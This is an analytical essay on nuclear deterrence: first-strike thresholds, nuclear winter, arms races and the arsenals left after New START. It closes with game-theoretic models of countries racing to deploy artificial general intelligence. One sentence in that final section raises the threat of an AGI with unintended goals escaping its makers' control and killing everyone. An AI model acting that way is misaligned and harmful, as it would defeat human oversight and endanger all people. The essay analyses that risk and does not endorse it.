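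If a first strike alone is enough to damage the climate, the attacker suffers even if nobody retaliates. This shared cost matters most when an attacker could destroy all of its enemy's weapons. Retaliation would then be impossible, so C1 would be zero, and without a shared cost the slightest fear of attack would justify striking. With a shared cost of 400, striking would be justified only if the chance of being attacked were above 80%. The climate damage would strongly deter a first strike, but it would not restrain a leader who was sure that an equally ruinous attack was coming.

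The disaster might happen only if the victim retaliates. For example, an attack on remote missile silos would send relatively little soot into the upper atmosphere. The victim's leaders could still burn the attacker's cities, but the smoke would starve their own survivors. The worse this shared harm would be, the harder it is to believe their threat to retaliate.

This can make a first strike more attractive than it would be without the danger of nuclear winter. If retaliation is certain and there is no shared loss, the threshold is 60%. With a shared loss of 400 but only a 10% chance that the victim will retaliate, the attacker loses 46 on average by striking first. If the attacker's own leaders would also be too afraid to retaliate, being struck means a loss of only 100, so the threshold falls to 46%. With these numbers, the danger of nuclear winter encourages a first strike whenever the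 chance of retaliation is below about 13%.

The victim might still retaliate out of anger, or fire a few weapons at military targets that would not burn much. The attacker could not count on restraint, but in this case its safety depends on the victim's decision, so calling the destruction "self-assured" is misleading.

*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) roughly estimated that severe climatic effects would begin at a few hundred explosions over cities, or at 2,000 to 3,000 large ground-level explosions on targets such as silos, mainly because of dust. The United States has 450 silos today, so an attack with two warheads on each would use 900, well below the threshold for ground-level explosions. But an attacker trying to disarm the United States would also want to hit bomber bases, submarine ports and command centres, some of which are in or near cities. Sagan also expected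 many fires even in an attack that avoided cities. A real first strike could fall above or below the threshold for severe effects, and the estimates came from crude early models.

A nuclear war would also harm countries that have no say in whether it starts. Robock and Toon write that a war between India and Pakistan could cut farm output in parts of the United States and China by about 20% for four years. That would be a disaster for Americans and Chinese, but it gives Indian and Pakistani leaders a reason for restraint only if they care about harm to those countries.

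### Do leaders count the shared cost?

Nuclear winter has influenced speeches more than war planning. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. Robock and Toon complained in 2012 that military planners treated environmental effects as collateral damage, and that treaties were based only on how many weapons a country needed to destroy its opponent's forces. Gorbachev's later remarks are the best evidence to the contrary, but they concern disarmament, and nobody has shown that fear of nuclear winter stopped a leader from striking first in a crisis.

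Britain, France and Russia voted against setting up the United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war. They may have objected less to the science than to the pressure to disarm that the panel could create. But the vote still suggests that they don't plan around nuclear winter, since governments that did would presumably want better estimates of it.

In the main example, a leader who ignores the shared cost has a threshold of 60%, while a rival who expects a shared cost of 400 has a threshold of 92%. The rival is less likely to strike first, but may also be easier to coerce. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that making conflict more harmful does not always make it less likely. In their model, when conflict does little harm and going first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be aggressive.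 Otherwise, each side becomes less aggressive when it expects aggression, so a side can gain by looking tough. A large shared cost could therefore make brinkmanship the main danger instead of panic.

### Promising not to strike first

A government can try to calm its rival by promising no first use, meaning that it will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China has promised this since 1964, and India has made a similar promise with some exceptions. If the rival would strike first only when it put the risk of being attacked above 60%, a promise that lowered its estimate from 70% to 50% would keep it from striking.

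A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is hard to trust because a government planning a surprise attack would make the same promise. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, few Western planners believed it, and Russia dropped it in 1993. The promise is easier to believe from a country whose weapons would be little use in a first strike, such as one with enough missiles to destroy cities but too few to destroy its rival's silos. American allies object to a believable promise from the United States because they rely on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional invasion.

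It is also hard to persuade governments to want their enemy to feel safe. Schelling thought the United States could benefit if Soviet forces were invulnerable to an American attack, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to strike first. But when Kent and a colleague proposed a new approach to arms control in the 1980s, a group of American officials objected that it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. They withdrew the criticism only after vigorous protest.

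### Taking missiles off alert

Governments can also make their missiles slower to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. This gives leaders time to discover that a warning of attack is false. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without any bad results, although relations with Moscow were unusually good at the time.

In a crisis, though, both sides might rush to get their missiles ready again, and whoever finished first would have a brief chance to attack a rival that could not respond. Kent instead wanted leaders to send submarines to sea and prepare bombers for take-off early in a crisis, because this makes them harder to destroy, and to regard it as stabilising when the other side did the same.

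Kent's index covers only the forces, not how frightened leaders interpret them. Suppose that putting bombers on alert raises the rival's threshold for striking first from 60% to 80%, because an attack would now destroy fewer of them. If the rival also takes the alert as preparation for war, and its estimate of the risk of being attacked rises from 40% to 85%, that estimate now exceeds the threshold. The rival then strikes first because of an alert that was meant to prevent an attack.

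The objection to taking missiles off alert is strongest for missiles in silos, because an enemy can find them. A submarine at sea can be safe even if it needs a day to prepare for launch. Submarines also come closest to the kinds of forces that Kent and Schelling wanted. Kent preferred forces that can survive without anyone having to act in a crisis. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

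### Arsenals too small to cause nuclear winter

Baum (2015), in *Winter-Safe Deterrence*, proposes limiting the world to about 50 nuclear weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Baum admits that nobody knows exactly at what number the danger begins. But because a permanent collapse of civilisation would also harm all future generations, Baum would start with a low limit and raise it only if research showed that more weapons were safe.

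A low limit on missiles would make cheating more dangerous. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict* (first published in 1960), points out that fear of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missiles. Suppose a country needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 20 missiles, ten survive an attack. But if the attacker has hidden another 20, only five survive, too few to retaliate. If both sides have 200, hiding another 20 reduces the number of survivors only from 100 to 95.

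Removing the danger of nuclear winter would also remove the caution it creates. In the main example, the threshold for striking first would fall from 92% to 60%. But a country that was attacked would lose 100 instead of 500, so its expected loss from being attacked would rise only if war became more than five times as likely. People in countries outside the war would gain even more, since nuclear winter accounts for most of what they stand to lose.

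Baum accepts that governments would want other ways to deter attacks, and considers replacements such as non-contagious biological weapons and high-altitude nuclear explosions that damage electrical equipment. A non-contagious weapon such as anthrax would not cause a nuclear winter, but an international treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975. A government that abandoned the ban to make deterrence safer could also start a race to develop contagious weapons, which Baum rejects because they could cause a global catastrophe.

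Submarines might let countries keep a few nuclear weapons safe. Britain has had at least one armed submarine at sea at all times since 1969, and for years each submarine on patrol could carry up to 40 warheads, most of Baum's limit for the entire world. A submarine with five warheads would be just as hard to find. But if a country had only one submarine, an enemy that happened to find it could destroy the country's whole arsenal.

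## Did nuclear rivals stop racing once neither could win a war?

They did not stop. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building and improving nuclear weapons for about twenty years after each became able to destroy the other in retaliation. Today the United States and Russia are replacing nearly every part of their arsenals. Yet the two sides have never fought a war against each other.

The theory of the nuclear revolution explains the peace better. The American political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz developed it, mostly in the 1980s. Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a strong country could protect itself by winning. When both sides have second-strike capability, the loser can still destroy the winner. Jervis and Waltz concluded that, beyond a certain point, having more or better weapons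 than the other side makes no difference. Waltz even thought the world might be safer if nuclear weapons spread slowly to more countries.

Paul Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books by critics of the theory, sets out what it predicts about countries with secure second-strike forces. The main predictions are:

1. They will not fight major wars against each other.
2. They will have little reason to race for more or better weapons.
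3. They will have few crises, because the country defending what it already has usually cares more than its challenger and will accept more risk.
4. They will worry less about relative gains, meaning whether a rival gets more than they do out of a treaty, an ally or a piece of territory.

### Peace between nuclear powers

The first prediction has held up well. The nearest thing to an exception is the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. It is the only war between two nuclear-armed countries in the Correlates of War dataset, where a war is a conflict with at least about 1,000 battle deaths. Soviet and Chinese troops also fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. None of these conflicts approached the scale of the world wars. Defenders of the theory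 can add that it did not fully apply to China in 1969 or to India and Pakistan in 1999, because their arsenals were small and vulnerable.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons had been essentially irrelevant to the long peace. American and Soviet leaders had lived through the Second World War and would not have wanted another fought with tanks and bombers. Both countries were also fairly content with what they had won in that war. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism by revolution and subversion, which did not require invading Western Europe, and they had seen how much American factories could produce in a long war. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and a conventional world war to jumping from the fifth. The higher jump is more frightening, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would make either.

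Jervis replied that leaders often start conventional wars because they hope to win quickly and with few losses. Hitler did this in 1939, only two decades after the First World War had shown how bad a long war could be. No leader can reasonably hope for such a victory over a country that can still destroy their cities after losing every battle.

I find Jervis more convincing about leaders who like to gamble, and Mueller more convincing about the cautious leaders who governed in Washington and Moscow for most of the Cold War. Nobody can check what those leaders would have done without nuclear weapons. If Mueller is right, a weapon that could end humanity would add very little to deterrence, because the prospect of a less destructive war would already deter such leaders.

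### The fear of losing control

Even if nuclear weapons did keep the peace, it is not obvious how. If two leaders had perfect control over their forces, neither would start a nuclear war, so they could fight a conventional one in reasonable safety. Strategists call this Cold War worry about "too much stability" the stability-instability paradox. President Dwight Eisenhower heard a version of the argument at a meeting in 1958 and was sceptical. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping took it more seriously and warned that conventional war was still possible because perhaps nobody would dare to use nuclear weapons.

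Avey thinks the missing part of the explanation is fear of inadvertent escalation, in which a war becomes nuclear although the top leaders never meant it to. In Schelling's brinkmanship, leaders create this danger on purpose and use it, but it can also arise without anyone intending it. A conventional attack that happens to damage the enemy's nuclear forces could be enough to make the war nuclear.

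Brendan Green, one of the critics Avey reviews, objects that if irrational accidents can start a nuclear war during a crisis, they should threaten peace all the time. Avey answers that the danger varies. As a crisis gets worse, both sides put forces on alert, disperse missiles and start procedures that they have never tried together. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States went ahead with a previously scheduled long-range missile test, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Leaders also learn about the danger as a crisis develops, since few of them study alert procedures in detail in peacetime. Their fear therefore tends to grow just as war becomes more likely.

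The Kargil War fits this account, since India and Pakistan fought when the risk of losing control was low. The fighting took place in a remote area, both governments had made fairly clear what they would not tolerate, and they could still talk to each other. India also held back from widening the war, partly because Pakistan had given its commanders some authority over nuclear weapons. But Avey thinks Pakistan withdrew mainly because it was losing and had little support abroad, so Kargil is only modest evidence for the nuclear part of the account.

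If Avey is right, the peace depends on leaders not having complete control of their weapons, which is uncomfortable to rely on. His explanation also helps explain how peace and racing can coexist. A leader frightened by a spy plane over Siberia has a strong reason to end the crisis that day, but can approve a new missile in a budget meeting without feeling that fear.

### Crises and relative gains

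The record on crises is mixed. The worst crises between the superpowers, over Berlin and Cuba, came between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate was still doubtful. The superpowers had fewer direct confrontations afterwards, as the theory predicts, although American forces went on alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and relations became very tense again in the early 1980s. India and Pakistan have had repeated crises since 1998.

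Both sides in a crisis can believe they are defending the status quo. The Soviet Union wanted Western troops out of Berlin partly because it feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. The United States thought it was defending a city it had a right to be in. The historian Francis Gavin, another of the critics, argues that the existence of nuclear weapons caused the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

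The prediction about relative gains was the least accurate. The United States worked hard to stop enemies and allies from getting nuclear weapons, which makes little sense if another country's arsenal is nothing to worry about. Green found in declassified documents that Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter used arms control talks to compete with the Soviet Union. They tried to limit the number of missiles, where the Soviets were ahead, while keeping American advantages in quality.

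### The arms race after mutual vulnerability

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The American stockpile had peaked at 31,255 in 1967, but the Soviet stockpile grew from about 6,000 in 1965 to about 40,000 in 1986. Much of this growth came after the Soviet Union was already able to destroy the United States in retaliation.

The American stockpile shrank in those years, but the number of warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers rose from roughly 4,000 in 1970 to more than 10,000 in the mid-1980s. This happened mainly because a new design let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States introduced a land-based missile with three such warheads in 1970. The Soviet SS-18 could carry ten, and so could the American MX, which entered service in 1986.

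Both countries also made their missiles more accurate, which matters most for counterforce. A common rough formula for the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is

chance = 1 − 0.5^((r / c)²),

where r is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and c is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If r and c are both 200 metres, the chance is 50%. If engineers cut c to 100 metres, it rises to 94%. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, they would have to double r, which takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Now suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and all of them work. About 250 silos survive the less accurate attack and only four survive the more accurate one.

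Destroying a city does not require this kind of accuracy. The United States also worked hard to track Soviet submarines, and in 1983 Reagan announced a programme to build missile defences. The Soviet Union moved some of its missiles onto trucks and trains and kept many of its submarines in protected waters near home. Each country was trying to escape mutual vulnerability or to stop the other from escaping it.

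Large cuts to the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals came only after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the Cold War ended. Mutual vulnerability alone cannot explain the shift from building up to cutting, because the two countries could destroy each other both in 1975, when their arsenals were growing, and in 1995, when they were dismantling warheads by the thousand.

### Why stalemate did not end the competition

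The four books Avey reviews all argue that governments kept racing for good strategic reasons, not because they were confused or because generals and arms manufacturers got their way.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that stalemate, in which neither side can win, is hard to reach and to keep. A few bombs may deter an attack in peacetime, because no leader wants to risk losing even one city. Once a war has begun, however, a small arsenal becomes an obvious target, since the enemy may think that destroying it is safer than leaving it alone. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union's small force made an American attack less likely but would have made Soviet losses much worse if war had come. A country in this position has a strong reason to build more weapons.

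Green also stresses that technology can undo a stalemate, as when better missile guidance makes silos vulnerable. But Green thinks a country can gain from competing even if it never comes close to winning a nuclear war. Its rival may have to protect submarines with money it would rather have spent on tanks, and the country's own allies may find its promises more convincing.

Gavin puts more weight on those promises. Few allies would have believed them if American leaders had accepted that the Soviet Union could always destroy American cities in return. Gavin also thinks the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons largely to preserve its freedom to act.

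Mark Bell studied Britain, South Africa and the United States and found that nuclear weapons made it easier for their governments to pursue goals they already had, such as supporting an ally or standing up to a stronger rival. Bell thinks nuclear weapons also made Pakistan bolder before the Kargil War, which suggests that being safer does not make a government like this less ambitious.

These arguments explain the superpowers better than they explain other nuclear states. Britain and France have been content with a few hundred warheads, much as the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts. Avey also points out that the United States has the safest territory of any nuclear power but has had some of the most ambitious nuclear policies. This fits Gavin's argument about allies, but fits poorly with the idea that countries build the most when their own territory is most threatened.

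The critics may also be too quick to dismiss domestic politics. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81% more than first planned and is at least four years late. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, note that the government rejected apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives. There may be a strategic reason for that, but industrial interests may also have played a part, as they did in Tirpitz's naval build-up.

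### Did earlier arms races end differently?

Political scientists have tried to count how often arms races lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965, using the growth of military spending to decide which pairs of countries had been racing.

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms race before the dispute** | 23 | 5 |
| **No arms race** | 3 | 68 |

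In Wallace's data, war followed 82% of the disputes with an arms race and 4% of those without one. Critics such as Erich Weede doubted this result. Wallace had split the two world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so a single war could be counted many times.

In 1983 Paul Diehl recombined these pairs and counted an arms race only if both countries had been increasing their military spending by about 8% a year for three years. Among his 86 disputes, war followed 3 of the 12 with an arms race (25%) and 10 of the 74 without one (14%). If one of those three wars had not happened, the first figure would have been 17%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

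In 1997 Susan Sample tried to settle the argument by studying great-power disputes from 1816 to 1993. She found that a dispute was more likely to end in war when both sides were building up their forces, but only before 1945. Later researchers looked beyond the great powers. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison found that long-standing rivals were more likely to fight if they had been in an arms race. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl reported in 2011 that this was mainly true of rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

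Sample's result is consistent both with nuclear weapons letting rivals race without fighting and with Mueller's view that great powers had turned against war for other reasons. There have been too few great-power wars since 1945 for statistics to separate the two explanations. Most of these studies also measure arms races by total military spending. Nuclear weapons are usually a small part of that spending, so a government could double its warheads without the increase showing up clearly in the data.

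It is just as hard to tell whether the earlier arms races caused wars. Countries that expect to fight arm first, so an arms race can be a sign that war is coming without making it more likely.

### What has happened since New START expired

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The last published counts, quoted by the Russian International Affairs Council, were 1,549 for Russia in 2022 and 1,419 for the United States in 2023. *New START on the Brink*, by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, reports that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit in 2024, but that the American government was highly confident there had been no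 large breach.

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The United States said it wanted a new agreement that included China. As of December 2026, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

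Either side can now increase its deployed force by loading stored warheads onto missiles that have room for more. An American commander estimated in March 2026 that Russia had about 2,600 warheads for its strategic forces, far more than the treaty let it deploy. Without the treaty's data exchanges, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether either side is adding warheads to its missiles.

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for all nine nuclear-armed countries in January 2026.

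| | Warheads |
|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100 to 2,200 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is more than 80% below its 1986 peak. It is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because of a new estimate of Russia's forces. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those being dismantled.

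All nine nuclear-armed countries are improving their arsenals. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Russia is close to finishing its own replacements, though its new heavy missile, Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed most of its test launches. China had about 620 warheads, up from 600 a year earlier, and already had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise its limit from 225 warheads to 260.

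On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's words from 1985. The three leaders promised to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts would be hard for him to make. Eyal (2026) points out in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race* that all three countries are still expanding and upgrading their forces. Their leaders accept the central claim of the nuclear revolution, at least in public, but don't draw Jervis and Waltz's conclusions from it.

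That may be starting to change in Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), a Pentagon review may put less emphasis on the ability to destroy or intercept an enemy's nuclear forces, a requirement that has driven much of the arms race. Elbridge Colby, one of the two officials leading the review, said in August that because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". But the review would also give more weight to smaller nuclear weapons for use in regional wars. The United States might build fewer weapons aimed at Chinese silos but become more ready to use a nuclear weapon first in a war over Taiwan.

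### Can retaliatory forces stay safe?

All of this assumes that second-strike forces will continue to survive an attack, which Lieber and Press doubt. In 2017 they estimated that an American land-based warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 54% in 1985 to more than 74%, and a submarine-launched warhead's chance from 9% to 80%. They think better sensors, faster communication and AI now also threaten forces that rely on hiding.

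Speed matters when attacking a missile carried on a truck. Suppose, using invented figures, that the truck can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction and a warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres.

| Time between last sighting and explosion | Area where the truck could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,963 km² | about 70 |
| 10 minutes | 218 km² | about 8 |
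| 1 minute | 2 km² | 1 |

An attacker who can keep watching a missile truck and redirect a warhead in flight needs far fewer weapons to destroy it than one who relies on an old satellite picture. AI could help by searching huge numbers of images for a few trucks.

In practice the truck's crew can use tunnels, forests, bad weather and decoys. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile missiles without a confirmed hit on a launcher, and Iraq is much smaller than Russia or China. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but the political scientist Christopher Clary, whose work Avey cites, argues that mobile missiles are still difficult to find and hit in most nuclear rivalries.

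An attacker also has to find nearly all of a country's mobile missiles. If each missile has a 95% chance of being destroyed, a country with 20 will have one left on average, and a 36% chance of having none. A country with 200 will have ten left on average, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000. These figures assume that each missile's fate is independent of the others', which would be wrong if the attacker had broken into the network that controls them all. Even so, having more missiles makes it more likely that some will survive, so a government that worries about better sensors may build more, as China seems to be doing. Kristensen and Korda think that China's recent deployments are meant to strengthen its second-strike capability.

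Missile defence gives China another reason. A defence that can stop 20 warheads is almost useless against 600. But if a surprise attack has already destroyed 95% of them, only 30 are left, and the same defence can stop two-thirds of those. Trump announced a plan for a national missile defence, Golden Dome, in 2025. China and Russia condemned it in a joint statement in May 2026 (Lee and Wang, 2026, *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US*).

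It is unclear whether Golden Dome could work. A 2025 study by the American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten North Korean missiles fired in quick succession, while their engines were still burning, might take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed because satellites in low orbits are always moving, and only a few are near the launch site at any moment. But Russian and Chinese planners can't be sure that the Americans won't find a better way, and a new missile force takes many years to build, so they may well respond to the defence they fear the Americans could build rather than the one that exists.

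AI could also make command systems faster or less reliable. Kristensen and Korda assume AI is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not for choosing targets or authorising a launch, though governments keep the details secret.

Submarines at sea are still the hardest forces to find. Some researchers expect new sensors to make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. Nobody has shown publicly that any country can track all of a major rival's missile submarines today, but this is limited evidence because a navy that could do it would keep it secret. Submarines are easier to attack in port or close to shore. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to destroy or damage Russian long-range bombers on their airfields. The American navy is now looking for ways to protect its submarines and their bases from drones and even anti-tank rockets, according to Peck (2026),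 in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*.

People can be confident in their country's submarines and still want more of them. In *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, Howard (2026), an American naval officer, has no doubt that the next class of submarines will be quiet enough to stay hidden. The navy plans to build twelve, with 16 missile tubes each, or 192 in all. The submarines they replace were built with 336 tubes, of which 280 are still in use. Howard thinks 192 will be too few to deter Russia and China at the same time, and wants the navy to build more.

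## Can a shared catastrophe fail to stop a race to deploy?

Some technologies, such as engineered organisms, could cause a disaster as soon as someone uses them, even if no enemy retaliates. Many researchers fear this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all or nearly all the mental work people do. If its makers failed to give it the goals they intended, it might escape their control and, at worst, kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it.

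Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however terrible, might not make rivals careful.

### Why the cost of disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, either of two countries can deploy AGI. The country that does so first, the leader, pays an investment I. There is a probability π that the AGI is safe, in which case the leader wins a prize worth V and the other country, the follower, may get a share S of it. If the AGI is not safe, both countries suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. On average they get

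leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the investment is 10, the chance of safe deployment is 50%, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. If the prize is worth 50 and a disaster does 100 in damage to each country, the leader loses 35 on average and the follower loses 50. Deploying is a bad gamble, but still 15 better than letting the rival do it. If the damage is 1,000, the leader loses 485 and the follower 500, and the difference is still 15. Each country's expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever one deploys, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

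Tan derives two thresholds from these payoffs. A country would rather lead than follow when

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

| Cost of disaster (D) | Prize above which countries race | Prize above which deployment is worth its risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Within it, both countries expect to lose by deploying, but each deploys anyway to stop the other from going first. A worse disaster widens this range without making either country more careful.

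### The contrast with a nuclear standoff

Tan thinks a nuclear standoff is different because a country that waits survives. If both sides can retaliate, neither attacks, and waiting is worth about zero. The size of the potential disaster therefore restrains an attacker. In this version, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before anyone can fire them. With the same numbers as before, a first strike makes sense only for a prize above 120 if the loss from disaster is 100, and above 1,020 if the loss is 1,000. With the larger loss and only a 5% chance of success, the prize must exceed 19,200.

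In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan contrasts the AGI race with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. A company can stay safe by not building such a product, but a country that quits the AGI race may still be destroyed if its rival carries on.

But Tan also assumes that the nuclear rival holds its fire if the other side waits, while the AGI rival deploys. In a real nuclear crisis, waiting may not be safe, which is why Ellsberg's threshold for striking first depends on the chance of being attacked. And in an AGI race, waiting is safe if the rival waits too.

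### What if the rival might hold back?

Suppose a country thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability r. If neither deploys, both get zero. With an investment of 10 and a 50% chance of safety, racing now makes sense when the prize is above

[10 + (1 − r) × 0.5 × D] / 0.5.

The table shows this threshold for three sizes of disaster.

| Chance that the rival deploys (r) | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
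|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 21 | 30 | 120 |
| 90% | 30 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 50% | 70 | 520 | 5,020 |
| 0% | 120 | 1,020 | 10,020 |

The cost of disaster cancels out only in the top row, where the rival is certain to deploy. When disaster costs 1,000, a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 20 to 120. For a prize worth 100, a country should then race only if it is more than 92% sure that its rival will deploy, or more than 99.2% sure if disaster costs 10,000. So a worse disaster restrains a country that has any real doubt that its rival will deploy.

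Such doubt may be hard to sustain, though. For any prize in Tan's suicide region, the countries are again in a stag hunt, so each should do whatever it expects the other to do. Tan's result describes what happens once both countries have given up on restraint, but it doesn't show that they have to give up on it.

Tan also compares leading and following at the same moment, although the model assumes that the chance of safe deployment rises with time spent on safety research. If waiting means the rival deploys a year later, the chance of safety might rise from 50% to 60%. With a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000, the country that waits then has an expected loss of 400 instead of 500. The threshold for racing rises from 20 to 220, even though the rival is certain to deploy. The exact cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy almost immediately.

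However, a country may race harder if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives itself a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival 45%, and is sure that the rival will deploy. It then believes that going first reduces the risk to everyone. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to −80, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds examples of it in statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. If the country instead thinks the rival is 90% likely to deploy, the threshold is 30, compared with 120 if it thought both sides equally careful. Slight overconfidence about its own safety can therefore remove most of the restraint that comes from doubting that the rival will deploy.

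### Models in which the risk restrains

Researchers had studied races like this for more than a decade before Tan. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest skill minus precautions finishes first, and its precautions set the chance that its AI is safe. Enmity between teams runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

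Suppose enmity is 1, and differences in skill can matter as much as differences in precautions. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity is 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. When enmity is 1, knowing more increases the risk. If two teams know each other's skill, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that sees a close rival behind it cuts precautions to stay ahead.

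Here, a worse disaster has the opposite effect to the one it has in Tan's model. Enmity measures how bad coming second is compared with a disaster, so it falls if disaster gets worse and coming second does not. If the drop from second place to disaster is as large as the drop from winning to second place, enmity is 0.5, and two teams take full precautions. The disaster does not cancel out, because a team that cuts precautions makes it more likely.

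Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between careful and accelerated development. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A careful country has a probability x of beating an accelerating one, and x is below one half. Neither country gains by abandoning mutual restraint if

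(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 20%. One country's average payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 60 | 36 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If the shared loss is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If it is 50, a country with a careful rival gets 60 by being careful and 34 by accelerating, so restraint is stable. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 however large the shared loss is, so mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues' result agrees with Tan's when the rival is sure to race. Tan says the results otherwise differ because Abraham and colleagues look at countries before a race has begun, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating.

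Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's acceleration creates the whole risk, and they note that the result could change if a second country's acceleration added to it. Suppose the shared loss is 50 when one country accelerates and 80 when both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then gets −14 by being careful and −20 by accelerating. Being careful is now better whatever the rival does, so neither country has a reason to race.

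In another version of the model, countries choose a pace every year until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns along the way. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives, restraint is stable if careful development earns at least 1.6 more a year than breaking away and accelerating. That condition may be hard to meet, since companies usually make more money by releasing better products sooner.

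*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in which a country that pauses for safety can still win. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two evenly matched countries compete for a winner-takes-all prize and skill mostly decides who wins, a country that pauses while its rival races has about an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence both first and safely.

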